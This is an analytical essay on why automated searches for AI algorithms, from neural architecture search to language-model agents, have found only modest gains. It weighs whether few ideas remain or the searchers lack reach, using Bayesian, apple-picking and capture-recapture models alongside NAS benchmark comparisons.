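# What Weak Automated Searches Reveal About Undiscovered AI Algorithms

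## The question: few ideas left, or searchers too weak to find them

Automated search for AI algorithms uses computer programs to propose and test changes to neural networks and how they learn. For about ten years, researchers have applied it to network architectures, optimizers (the rules that adjust a network's internal numbers during training) and whole training recipes. These searches have mostly produced modest gains, while people working by hand over the same years found some very large ones.

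In an early and famous case, Zoph and Le (2016) at Google, in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, had a program design networks for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories. The program trained 12,800 candidates, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. The best one got 3.65% of the test images wrong, 0.09 percentage points better than a comparable hand-made network but behind DenseNet-BC, a newer hand-made design, at 3.46%. A year later, other researchers at Google published the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which they had designed by hand. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that at 2017 computing budgets the Transformer needed about 77 times less computation than the LSTM, the older design it displaced, to do equally well.

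The comparison is rough because the units differ and a benchmark with an error rate already under 4% leaves little room for improvement. But the pattern continued after 2017. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counts 77 records in the speedrun, four of which credit an AI agent alongside a person (METR, 2026).

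Some specialists would dispute the word "modest". White, Safari and colleagues (2022) write in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field, that search has "already outpaced the best human-designed architectures on many tasks". Even if that is true, the puzzle remains, because it is about the size of the wins, and a search can win a benchmark by a tiny margin.

### What an algorithmic improvement is

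An algorithmic improvement gets the same performance out of less computation. Gundlach and colleagues measure the improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old recipe reaches some level of performance with computation C, and a new recipe reaches the same level with C/f(C), then the gain is f(C). A gain of 2 means the new recipe needs half as much computation as the old one.

The C in the brackets matters because an algorithm's advantage can only be stated for a given scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers and LSTMs, the Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. The figure of 77 comes from extending that trend.

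Improvements also differ in how much thought they take. METR rates the speedrun's records on a scale from shallow ideas to deep ideas to breakthroughs. Shallow ideas tune a setting or switch to a newer library. For example, one record lowered a cap on the model's outputs from 30 to 15. Deep ideas are new, or apply a technique from another field in a way that was not obvious. One breakthrough was Muon, an optimizer that a contestant invented for the speedrun and that developers of far larger models later adopted.

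### What a search consists of

White and colleagues divide a search into three parts. The search space is the set of algorithms the program can represent, which can number from a few thousand to more than 10²⁰. The searcher proposes candidates from that space, and a test estimates how good each one is.

Most of the computation in a search goes to the test. To score an architecture, the program must first train it, finding the internal numbers that minimize its errors on the training data, and then measure its errors on data held back from training. Searchers therefore use a proxy task, a small training run that stands in for the large one people care about. The yield of a search, meaning the improvement it finds for a given amount of effort, depends on all three parts.

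The simplest searcher samples candidates at random and keeps the best. An evolutionary searcher holds a population of candidates, copies the better ones with small random changes and drops the worse ones. Neither uses information about why a candidate did well.

Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. A small network, the controller, writes an architecture as a sequence of choices, setting the filter height, filter width and number of filters for each layer in turn. The program trains the resulting network for 50 passes over the data and turns its accuracy on held-back images into a reward R. It then shifts the controller's choices in proportion to R − b, where b is a running average of earlier results, so choices that led to better-than-average networks become more likely. The controller learns only from those scores. It isn't trained on any text, and it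 starts each project with no information about neural networks.

A language-model agent instead works in a loop. It reads the training code and earlier results, edits the code, runs an experiment and looks at the outcome. It starts with whatever the model learned from papers and public code, and in principle it can try any program that will run.

### Four explanations of a small yield

If a search runs for weeks and finds almost nothing, one possible explanation is that there are few undiscovered improvements, or only small ones, and a better searcher would have found just as little. The usual explanation for such a shortage is "fishing out", in which earlier searchers take the best or easiest ideas and later ones find less.

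The other explanation is that good ideas remain but the searcher is too weak to find them. The program could express these ideas, but its way of proposing candidates never leads to them. A searcher's reach is the share of good ideas it could ever find, however long it runs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot in an orchard that picks every apple up to a certain height and leaves the rest. Once the robot has cleared the lower branches, its failure to find more apples doesn't show whether any remain higher up.

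In practice, how far a search gets depends on its computing budget as well as its intelligence. In *AI-GAs*, which argues for automating as much of AI design as possible, Clune (2019) cites Darwinian evolution as proof that an unintelligent search can get very far, since this "remarkably unintelligent algorithm" produced the human mind. But Clune concedes that evolution took an unfathomable amount of computation, so its success gives little reason to expect as much from a search run on 800 graphics processors.

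Two other explanations are easy to confuse with these. Until someone rules them out, we can't conclude much about whether few ideas are left or the searchers are too weak to find them.

The search space may have been too narrow. In the CIFAR-10 search, Zoph and Le let the controller pick filter heights and widths of 1, 3, 5 or 7, filter counts of 24, 36, 48 or 64, and the connections between layers. No searcher, on any budget, could have found the Transformer in that space, because it did not include attention, the Transformer's central operation. White and colleagues observe that most popular search spaces are modeled on the best hand-made designs of the day, and that building in so much human knowledge makes the search easier while lowering the chance of finding anything truly new. A small yield from such a space may mean that the space contains few good ideas, but it doesn't show that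 few remain in AI research as a whole.

Another possibility is that the proxy task could not detect the gain, so the searcher proposed a good idea, tested it and discarded it. Language-model training shows how this could happen. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. In 2022 a second team replaced it with the Chinchilla rule, which calls for much more data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules perform about equally well in the range of small models the first team tested and diverge only at larger scales, with the newer rule worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. A search on small models would have found little difference between them. Some ideas might even hurt performance at small scale and improve it at large scale, and a small-scale test would reject them all.

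Proxy tasks can also lead researchers to the opposite error, accepting tricks that work only on small models. METR cautions that training a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) is probably very different from training one with 100 billion.

In principle, an experimenter can tell the four explanations apart by changing one part and holding the rest fixed. If a stronger searcher finds much more in the same space with the same test, the old searcher was the limit. Likewise, if widening the space or enlarging the proxy task greatly increases the yield, that part was the limit. A tie between searchers is harder to interpret. If random sampling does as well as evolution, the space may contain little worth finding, the test may be too coarse to rank what is there, or both searchers may be too weak to reach the good part of the space.

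### Karpathy and his critics

A public dispute in March 2026 was about these distinctions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, a short program in which a language-model agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small model and keeps the edits that help. It found real speed-ups within two days. According to *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn's (2026) report for Fortune, some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the older practice of automating the choice of a model's design and settings. Karpathy answered that neural architecture search "as it existed then" was such a weak version of this that it was "totally useless by comparison". His agent, by contrast, writes arbitrary code, learns from its previous experiments and can use the internet.

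Karpathy had already given a longer version on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers. Ordinary tuning adjusts hyperparameters, the settings a person fixes before training starts, such as the size of each learning step. An agent that can rewrite anything isn't limited to a fixed list of settings. It also works in sequence, so it can find a good value by repeatedly halving the interval, whereas a conventional sweep wastes computation by trying everything in parallel. The agent also doesn't need a person to change the code.

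The critics' best point came in a later Hacker News thread, where one of them granted that the agent could in theory invent new techniques but argued that established statistical tuning methods would have found most of its actual changes much faster. Karpathy partly agreed, saying that without more specific instructions the agent seemed "to currently default to something resembling hyperparameter tuning". When someone asked for a counterexample, Karpathy named two architecture changes that had helped, both of which the agent tried after being told to look for inspiration in the human speedrun code. Karpathy had also found the models "cagy" on open-ended problems, and attributed the absence of novel research to "half capability issue and half skill issue", meaning the skill of the people who set the agents up.

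Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) then ran the comparison in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* Classical methods reached a similar result about four times faster than a code-editing agent.

Both sides can be right, because Karpathy's claim is largely about the search space, which became enormously wider, and the critics' claim is about the searcher, which stayed in a familiar part of that space. Neither claim establishes how many good ideas lie in the rest. The result from Ferreira and colleagues does not test the "useless" remark either, because Karpathy was talking about neural architecture search and the classical methods they ran were hyperparameter tuners.

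Most people who have watched agents closely lean towards the view that the searchers are too weak. Cunningham and Shetty, both of METR, list Karpathy, the mathematician Terence Tao and the AI researchers Nathan Lambert and Ryan Greenblatt among those who describe agents as picking low-hanging fruit. Prime Intellect, a company that ran agents on the speedrun, likewise found them good at tuning and combining known methods but lacking in new ideas. These judgments concern the models available at the time, and Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation to find harder improvements.

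### The case for fishing out

Fewer people defend the poor-stock reading, that few large ideas are left, but the evidence for it deserves more weight than it usually gets. Gundlach and colleagues swapped out the components of a modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much computation each was worth. Most innovations contributed a factor of less than 1.5. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over the LSTM predicted a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Projected to 2023 compute budgets, the moves to the Transformer and to the Chinchilla rule made up 88% of the progress since 2012 that the researchers could account for (on a logarithmic scale, so that successive multipliers add up). On this reading, there were two very large improvements to find and many small ones, and the field had found both large ones by 2022. Any search that starts from a modern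 Transformer will then find only small improvements, however good the searcher.

This would also fit research in general. The newsletter essay *Does AI speed up research?* describes the familiar pattern in which output per researcher has fallen dramatically and only a sharp rise in the number of researchers has made up for it.

An earlier statistical study of more than 200 published language models suggests otherwise. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found no clear slowdown after the Transformer arrived, although progress should have slowed if ideas were running out. It credited the Transformer with only about a fifth of nine years' gains, or nearly two years' worth of progress.

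Gundlach and colleagues argue convincingly that an old idea whose benefit grows with scale will look like fresh progress for as long as budgets keep growing. They imagine a series of ever-larger Transformers, all built to the same improved design. The series gains about 63% in efficiency each year when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against plain Transformers, because the design has not changed since the first model. A steady trend is therefore weak evidence that new ideas kept coming.

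The concentration of past gains is weaker evidence for fishing out than it first appears. The 88% is a long extrapolation from models of under 30 million parameters. More importantly, it counts only the gains people found, so it can't show how many they missed. Someone who made the same tally in 2016, a year before the transformer was introduced, would presumably have seen many small refinements to the LSTM and might well have concluded that there were no major architectural improvements left to find.

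### Why forecasters care

Forecasters want to know how much faster AI would improve once automated researchers, AI systems that can do an AI researcher's whole job, take over the work. Better AI would make better automated researchers, which would improve AI further, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that this feedback could plausibly outpace the diminishing returns. Cunningham and Shetty argue that self-improvement depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain undiscovered and how often progress needs a deep one. The small yields from ten years of automated searches may be evidence about what remains, depending on why they were small. If little was left to find, a vast workforce of automated researchers would soon exhaust it. But if random sampling, evolution and early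 agents could not reach the good ideas, the small yields should barely change a forecast of what researchers with real insight would find.

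## A model of searchers with limited reach

How much a failed search should change a forecast depends on how likely the searcher was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose the world is either rich, with 20 undiscovered deep ideas, or poor, with 2. A search has probability p of finding any given idea, independently of the others, so in a world with K ideas it finds nothing with probability (1 − p)^K.

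A weak searcher with p = 0.01 comes back empty 82% of the time in the rich world (0.99²⁰) and 98% of the time in the poor one (0.99²). An empty search is thus 1.2 times as likely in the poor world. This number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by it. Someone who started at even odds should now put 55% on the poor world, which is hardly a change of mind. With p = 0.2 the same failure is nearly decisive:

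| Chance of finding each idea | Empty in the rich world | Empty in the poor world | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the poor world, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82% | 98% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 90% | 2.5 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 81% | 6.7 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 64% | 55 | 98% |

At p = 0 the ratio is exactly 1, and the search is no evidence at all, however much it cost.

### When nobody knows how good the searcher is

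In practice p is a guess. Search teams faced this problem after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how this and three other failed searches were turned into a map of where to look next. The team put the chance of detecting a beacon within range at 0.77, after allowing for possible crash damage to the beacons. Any spot the ships had covered therefore kept 23% of its earlier weight, while spots they had missed kept all of it.

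They still doubted the beacons, so they drew a second map on the assumption that both had failed. In April 2011 a new sonar search found the wreckage within a week, in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly and that was rated as likely on the second map. Investigators recovered one flight recorder with its beacon still attached, and the beacon gave no signal even when connected to a charged battery. A published comment, *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), points out that a team that ruled out the area as already searched would never have found the plane.

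Stone and colleagues think in hindsight that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location together. A forecaster can do the same for ideas. Suppose the forecaster gives even odds to the rich and poor worlds, and also to the searcher having p = 0.2 or p = 0.01. An empty search then has a 41% chance in the rich world and an 81% chance in the poor one. The likelihood ratio is just under 2, far closer to the weak searcher's 1.2 than to the strong searcher's 55, so the probability of the poor world rises only from 50% to 66%. The empty search is also evidence that the searcher is weak, and raises the probability of that from 50% to 73%.

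Repeating the search adds evidence only if each run could find ideas that earlier runs missed. If the weak searcher has an independent 1% chance of finding each idea on every run, twenty empty runs give a likelihood ratio of 37. But p = 0.01 could also mean that the searcher can think of only one idea in a hundred, and that it finds all of those on its first run. In that case the first empty run gives a ratio of 1.2, and nineteen more don't change it.

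### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty give this second possibility a precise form. Their orchard has two kinds of picker, humans and agents, and the equation for the share of apples still on the tree is:

remaining = λ·exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·exp(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ (lambda), the agent's reach, is the share of apples low enough for an agent to pick. The amounts spent on human and agent effort are x_H and x_A. The rates r_H and r_A measure how quickly each picker finds the remaining apples within reach, per unit of spending. The exponentials appear because each picker finds a constant fraction of what is left, so every unit of effort brings in less than the one before. The first term covers the low apples, which both humans and agents pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans pick.

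To find the agent's plateau, set human spending to zero. The equation becomes:

remaining = λ·exp(−r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)

As spending on the agent grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second doesn't change. The total the agent finds approaches λ but never passes it. A cheaper or faster agent has a larger r_A, so it approaches the same limit sooner.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and picks ten times as fast as a human for the same money (λ = 0.3, r_A = 10, r_H = 1). After 0.1 units of spending, an agent working alone has 19% of the apples and a human working alone has 9.5%. At about 0.34 units, each has 29%. After that, the human has more, while the agent stays below 30%.

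Cunningham and Shetty propose using this crossing point to measure an agent's ability, expressed as the amount of human work the agent can match. Their rough estimates for March 2026 are about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. Under either estimate, a second run of an agent on the same code adds less than the first, because the first has already taken the apples that both could reach.

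A lab that spends its money well will stop before the plateau. It should switch back to humans when another dollar buys as many apples from them as from the agent, and setting the two returns equal gives a fixed limit on agent spending:

x_A = (1/r_A)·ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

With the numbers above, the limit is 0.135 units. By then the agent has found 22% of all the apples, or about three quarters of those it could ever reach. So if a team stopped using a searcher, that doesn't show the searcher had found everything it could.

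### Two stocks with the same yield curve

The model describes shares of the stock of ideas, but a forecaster wants to know the stock's size. If the stock starts with S ideas, an agent working alone will have found λS(1 − exp(−r_A·x_A)) of them after spending x_A. Reach λ and stock S enter this formula only as a product, so for a given r_A, any two worlds with the same λS produce the same curve.

Suppose one world has 30 ideas, all within the agent's reach, and another has 100 ideas with a reach of 0.3. In both, λS is 30:

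| Agent effort (r_A·x_A) | Found, in either world | Left in the world of 30 | Left in the world of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 11.0 | 81.0 |
| 2 | 25.9 | 4.1 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 1.5 | 71.5 |
| 5 | 29.8 | 0.2 | 70.2 |

The observer sees only the first two columns. With more effort, the observer can better estimate where the plateau lies, but still can't tell whether the agent has found almost everything in the world or less than half of it.

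Ecologists have the same trouble when they estimate an animal population from the animals they trap. If some animals never enter traps, ecologists can at best estimate the number that do. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) shows that the trouble persists even when every animal can be caught but some are harder to catch than others.

In one of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being trapped during six rounds. Two different assumptions about how catchability varies predict exactly the same catch records, but for 100 animals caught, one implies that 22 more were missed and the other implies 15. In another example, two standard statistical curves predict almost the same records, but one implies 83 missed animals and the other 156.

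This matters for AI search because ideas surely vary in how hard they are to find. The apple-picking model simplifies this by treating some ideas as easy and the rest as impossible, but letting difficulty vary gradually does not make the estimate reliable. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) makes the general point that anyone who estimates the size of a partly unseen population must assume something about how the unseen members relate to the seen ones. The data can't test that assumption, and models that fit the observations equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. The paper advises analysts who can't justify any such assumption not to publish an estimate.

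*STADS* (2018) applies ecologists' species statistics to automated software testing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to trigger bugs. If many kinds of behavior have appeared only once so far, the tester probably has more to find. The paper hypothesizes that these rare finds carry information about what remains undiscovered within the tester's search space. For an AI search, similar statistics could show whether the searcher is close to its own plateau, but not how much lies beyond it.

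### Rare records without depletion

Yields can also fall without searchers using anything up. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models researchers as drawing new production techniques at random from a probability distribution. A draw counts as a breakthrough only if it beats the best technique so far, so breakthroughs become harder to find as the best technique improves. Kortum, an economist, wanted to explain why patenting had stayed roughly constant over forty years while research employment rose sharply.

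The working-paper version, Kortum (1994), *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, contains the short argument behind this. Suppose researchers have made n independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Each draw is equally likely to be the best of the n, so the chance that the latest one is a new record is 1/n. The expected number of records is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.58.

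That sum grows slowly. A hundred draws produce about five records, a thousand produce seven or eight, and ten thousand produce about ten. Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks. If those had been independent random draws (they weren't, since the controller learned as it went), about ten would have set a record, and another 12,800 would have added only 0.7 of a record on average. Records would have become rarer even though the distribution was as rich in good networks at the end as at the start.

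The formula holds for any continuous distribution, so a count of records can't show how much better the best undiscovered idea is. The amount by which each record beats the last is more informative. Kortum shows that if quality follows a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy upper tail, this gain is the same percentage on average, however advanced the field has become. With the thinner exponential tail, the gain is the same absolute amount on average, so it shrinks as a percentage. If quality has a ceiling, the gains must eventually shrink towards nothing. When records become rarer, it is therefore a more hopeful sign if the gains aren't also shrinking.

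Even this evidence concerns one searcher's distribution. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, observes that with a constant number of researchers, the frequency of innovations falls towards zero if they "keep searching through the same old distribution". If they instead learn from each advance where to look next, the whole distribution shifts upwards and innovations can keep arriving at a steady rate. Random sampling clearly draws from a fixed distribution, while a person who understands why the last idea worked draws from a different one.

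In Kortum's model, draws are random, so the current best is enough to predict how hard the next record will be, but in the apple-picking model an observer also needs to know who did the picking. Imagine a tree with 100 apples, 30 of them low. If an agent has picked 30, all 70 that remain are high, and another agent of the same kind will find nothing. If a human has picked 30 without favoring either kind, 21 low apples remain for an agent to collect. Two training recipes that perform equally well can therefore leave very different amounts for an agent to find, and an agent's success on code that only people have tuned is a poor guide to how it would do on a second attempt.

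### Ways to measure the stock

Once a searcher stalls after D discoveries, the apple-picking model gives D = λS, where both λ and S are unknown. To find S, an experimenter can force λ to equal 1, measure λ separately, or vary λ and see whether D changes.

Forcing λ to 1 means testing every candidate in the search space, which leaves none out of reach and identifies the best one. The result is complete, but only for that space and that test. This is impractical for large spaces, since a million machines testing one candidate per second each would need about three million years to test 10²⁰ candidates. Random sampling is a weak substitute. If 3,000 random candidates include no good ones, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand candidates in the space is good. In a space of 10²⁰, there could still be almost 10¹⁷ good candidates.

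Measuring λ requires ideas already known to exist. The experimenter removes known improvements from a training recipe, gives the searcher the older version and counts how many it rediscovers. If it recovers 6 of 20, its estimated reach is 0.3, and 30 new finds at the plateau would imply a stock of about 100. With only 20 test ideas, the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for reach runs from about 0.12 to 0.54, which corresponds to a stock of between 55 and 250. The test can still identify a useless search, because if the searcher recovers none of the 20, its failure to find anything new is little evidence that the stock is small.

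Software engineers tried a similar method decades ago. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces it to a 1972 proposal to plant artificial bugs in a program before testing it. If testers find half the planted bugs, they have presumably found about half the real ones. Critics replied that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones. In that case, testers find a larger share of the planted bugs than of the real ones, so the method underestimates how many real bugs remain.

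Known AI ideas probably have the same bias, because the ideas people found are likely to be easier to find, on average, than the ones everybody missed. A language model has a further advantage, because its training data may describe the hidden idea, in which case recovering it would show memory rather than reach. A rediscovery test is most convincing if the idea is newer than the model's training data, or if the searcher isn't trained on text at all, like a plain evolutionary program.

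The remaining method is to send in a second searcher with a longer reach, keeping the space and the test the same. In the two worlds where the first agent stalled at 30, an agent with a reach of 0.6 would eventually find 30 more ideas in the world of 100 and none in the world of 30. Any new find proves that the first agent had not exhausted the stock. If the second agent finds nothing new, the meaning of that result depends on how strong the agent is, as in the opening calculation. With a 20% chance of finding each of the 70 hidden ideas, it would miss all of them less than once in a million tries. With a 1% chance, it would miss them all about half the time. The method can therefore quickly show that a stock is larger than it looked, but it can show that the stock is small only if there is independent evidence that the second searcher is strong.

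### Estimating from the overlap between two searchers

If two searchers of unknown ability work on the same problem, the number of ideas they both find can be used to estimate the total number to be found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, when they mark the animals caught on one day and count the marked ones among those caught on the next. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derived the estimate for two people looking for misprints, and it can also be applied to ideas.

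Let S be the number of ideas in the stock, and suppose the first searcher finds each idea with probability p and the second with probability q. The first should find about Sp ideas and the second about Sq, with about Spq in common. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third cancels p and q and leaves S. For example, if the searchers find 20 and 30 ideas, with 15 in common, the estimate of S is 20 × 30 / 15 = 40. Together they have found 35 different ideas, so about 5 remain.

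Polya calls it an essential assumption that the two searchers' chances are independent. This assumption is doubtful for ideas, because both searchers are likely to favor the same easy ones. Suppose there are 100 ideas, of which 40 are easy and 60 are too hard for either searcher to find. If the first searcher finds half the easy ideas and the second finds three quarters of them, they will have about 20 and 30 ideas, with 15 in common, as before. The estimate is again 40, which leaves out all 60 hard ideas.

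Giving the searchers a small chance of finding the hard ideas improves the estimate only a little. If each finds any given hard idea 5% of the time, the expected finds rise to 23 and 33, with about 15.15 shared, and the estimate rises to 50, still half the true number. In general, the method gives S × (average p × average q) / (average of pq). When ideas that are easy for one searcher are also easy for the other, the average of pq is larger than the product of the two averages, so the estimate is too low. Searchers with opposite specialties share few finds, so the estimate is too high.

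Briand and colleagues tested this on eight software requirements documents whose defects they already knew. Each document contained 15 to 29 defects, and six to eight professionals had inspected it. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors they were rather inaccurate. The researchers recommended a more elaborate formula, which allowed some defects to be harder to find than others and gave better estimates.

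Two AI agents are probably less independent than two inspectors, because they have learned from much the same papers and public code and usually begin from the same training recipe. Heavy overlap between their finds is therefore weak evidence that little remains to be found. Someone also has to decide which finds count as the same idea. In the defect study, two people merged the inspectors' lists by hand. Merging would be harder when two edits to a training program use different code but have nearly the same effect.

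### What the model leaves out

The analysis so far treats ideas as independent. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that in their model, the chance of finding one apple does not depend on which others have already been picked. But people can direct their attention, and one discovery often shows them where to look next. Cunningham and Shetty regard the orchard as a simplified version of a bumpy landscape, and conjecture that agents are good at climbing nearby hills and worse at finding distant ones.

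The values of ideas aren't independent either. Gundlach and colleagues measured gains that overlapped, and if two undiscovered ideas solve the same problem, finding one can make the other nearly worthless. So 100 ideas together may yield far less improvement than the sum of their separately measured gains. Counting ideas also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a new optimizer, although one deep idea may be worth more than all the undiscovered shallow ones combined.

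The models also fix the size of the stock at the start, whereas real discoveries can make new ones possible. Cunningham and Shetty say that each human discovery makes room for agent discoveries, and that they have assumed this away. They also sketch a version in which the robot grows taller as it harvests, but the tree still grows no new apples. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) builds a model around this effect. If an idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N known ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes, and every new ingredient doubles the number. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 recipes and twenty allow about a million, though most will be useless.

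According to Jones, the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially. This fits the combining of ideas better than Kortum's model, which predicts a constant flow of valuable new ideas even as the number of researchers grows. Patents are a rough proxy for AI algorithms, but the same mechanism is easy to recognize in AI. Nobody could have improved the Transformer's attention layers before the Transformer existed. If a deep find makes a new set of shallow ones possible, a weak searcher that has stalled can start finding improvements again without becoming more capable, and its earlier plateau will understate what it can do afterwards.

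## Architecture search in fixed cell spaces, 2016 to 2020

*NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) trained every one of the roughly 423,000 networks in a small space of image classifiers and published the results as a table. For at least this search space, then, anyone can check how many good designs a search missed. The space belongs to a line of work that Zoph and Le started in 2016, and the table largely explains why the gains from that work were so small.

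### From a controller to evolution

Zoph and Le's controller is a recurrent network, which produces its output one item at a time and feeds each item back in before producing the next. For each choice, such as a filter height, it computes a probability for every option and picks one at random according to those probabilities. At each new layer, it also computes the probability of connecting that layer to each earlier one. The networks it designed had 6 layers at first, and the number of layers rose by 2 after every 1,600 networks.

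A hundred copies of the controller each drew eight networks at a time. The reward for network k, R_k, was its best accuracy on held-back images during the last five passes of training, cubed. Cubing stretches the differences near the top, so that accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 become 0.73 and 0.86. The program then moved the controller's parameters θ in this direction:

(1/m) · Σ_k Σ_t (R_k − b) · ∇_θ log P(a_t | a_1, …, a_(t−1); θ)

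Here m is the number of networks in the batch, a_t is the t-th choice made for network k, and b is the running average of earlier results. Moving along the gradient of log P makes the same choice more likely. Each network gets a single score, so the update also reinforces any bad choices in a good network. The search can tell which choices are good only by averaging over thousands of networks.

Zoph and Le did part of the design by hand. They placed pooling layers, which shrink the image, at two fixed depths, and the best network the search found had an error of 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer, which raised the number of parameters from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and lowered the error to 3.65%, the figure they are known for.

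They also searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that a language model like the LSTM applies at each word. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, their best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. An ordinary LSTM later reached 57.3 with less than half as many parameters, according to *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019). The LSTM's developers trained it with DropConnect, which switches off random connections during training.

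Designing a network layer by layer creates an enormous search space. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), a team that again included Zoph and Le had the controller design only two small modules, called cells. A normal cell keeps the image the same size, and a reduction cell shrinks it. The team set the order, number and width of the cells by hand.

Each cell has five steps. Each step takes two earlier outputs, applies one of eight standard operations to each and adds the results. Most of the operations are convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image. The first step has two earlier outputs to choose from and the fifth has six, so there are (2·3·4·5·6)² × 8¹⁰, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, ways to describe a cell. That makes about 3 × 10²⁹ pairs of cells, although many of them describe the same network.

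*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept this space and replaced the controller with evolution. The program starts with a population of 100 random networks. At each step it draws 25 of them, copies the most accurate and usually makes one random change to the copy, either rerouting an input or swapping an operation. It trains the copy, adds it to the population and deletes the oldest member, however accurate. Real and colleagues suggest that deleting the oldest protects the search from lucky scores, since a design can survive only if its copies also do well when the program retrains them.

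The search tried 20,000 networks, using 450 graphics processors for about a week, and produced AmoebaNet-A. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 3.34%, compared with 3.41% for the controller's best network at about the same size. On ImageNet, a much harder benchmark with 1,000 categories, an enlarged version classified 82.8% of images correctly. Among networks of similar size in the comparison, the controller's reached 82.7% and the best hand-designed one 81.5%. A version more than five times larger set a record of 83.9%.

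A gain of 1.3 points over hand designs is genuine but modest. Real and colleagues also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under identical conditions. Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search and seemed to be approaching the same final accuracy, evolution more quickly. That accuracy could be the highest the space allows, or a limit that the two methods happened to share.

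### How much better than random?

Later methods cut a search from thousands of processor-days to a few by sharing weights among candidates. The program trains one large network that contains every candidate as a subset of its connections. For each batch of images, it switches on one candidate and updates only its weights. Afterwards it can score any candidate without training it separately. ENAS combines weight sharing with a controller. DARTS starts with a weighted blend of all the operations at each position, adjusts the blend by gradient descent, and keeps the operation with the largest weight.

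Li and Talwalkar tested how much the search itself contributed. Earlier papers had compared architecture search methods with 1, 8 or 24 random networks. Li and Talwalkar ran two versions of random search in the same space as DARTS, with about as much computation. The first began training more than 700 random networks and kept only the top quarter at each stage. The second used weight sharing but drew its candidates at random.

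On CIFAR-10, the first version's best network had an average error of 3.03% and the second's had 2.85%, compared with a published 2.76% for DARTS. On Penn Treebank, the second version reached a perplexity of 55.5 and DARTS reached 55.7. Luck accounts for differences of this size, since a repeat of the second version on Penn Treebank gave 56.5, and six runs on CIFAR-10 gave errors from 2.85% to 3.00%. Those six runs averaged 2.92%, so DARTS probably kept a small lead on CIFAR-10. An LSTM with a hand-designed output layer beat every searched cell on Penn Treebank, with a perplexity of 54.4.

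A cruder baseline is to draw one network at random and train it, with no search. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) calls this random sampling, as distinct from random search, which draws many networks and keeps the best. The average result of random sampling is the average of the space. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) compared random sampling with four search methods, each run ten times. On CIFAR-10, the random networks averaged 96.48% accuracy, and the four methods averaged between 95.99% and 96.86%. On Penn Treebank, random sampling beat DARTS and NAO and roughly tied with ENAS.

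*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) extended the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the searched networks did worse on average than the random ones. The largest gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points. Changes to the training procedure, including longer training, more filters and blanking out part of each image, made a difference of more than 3 points on the same random networks.

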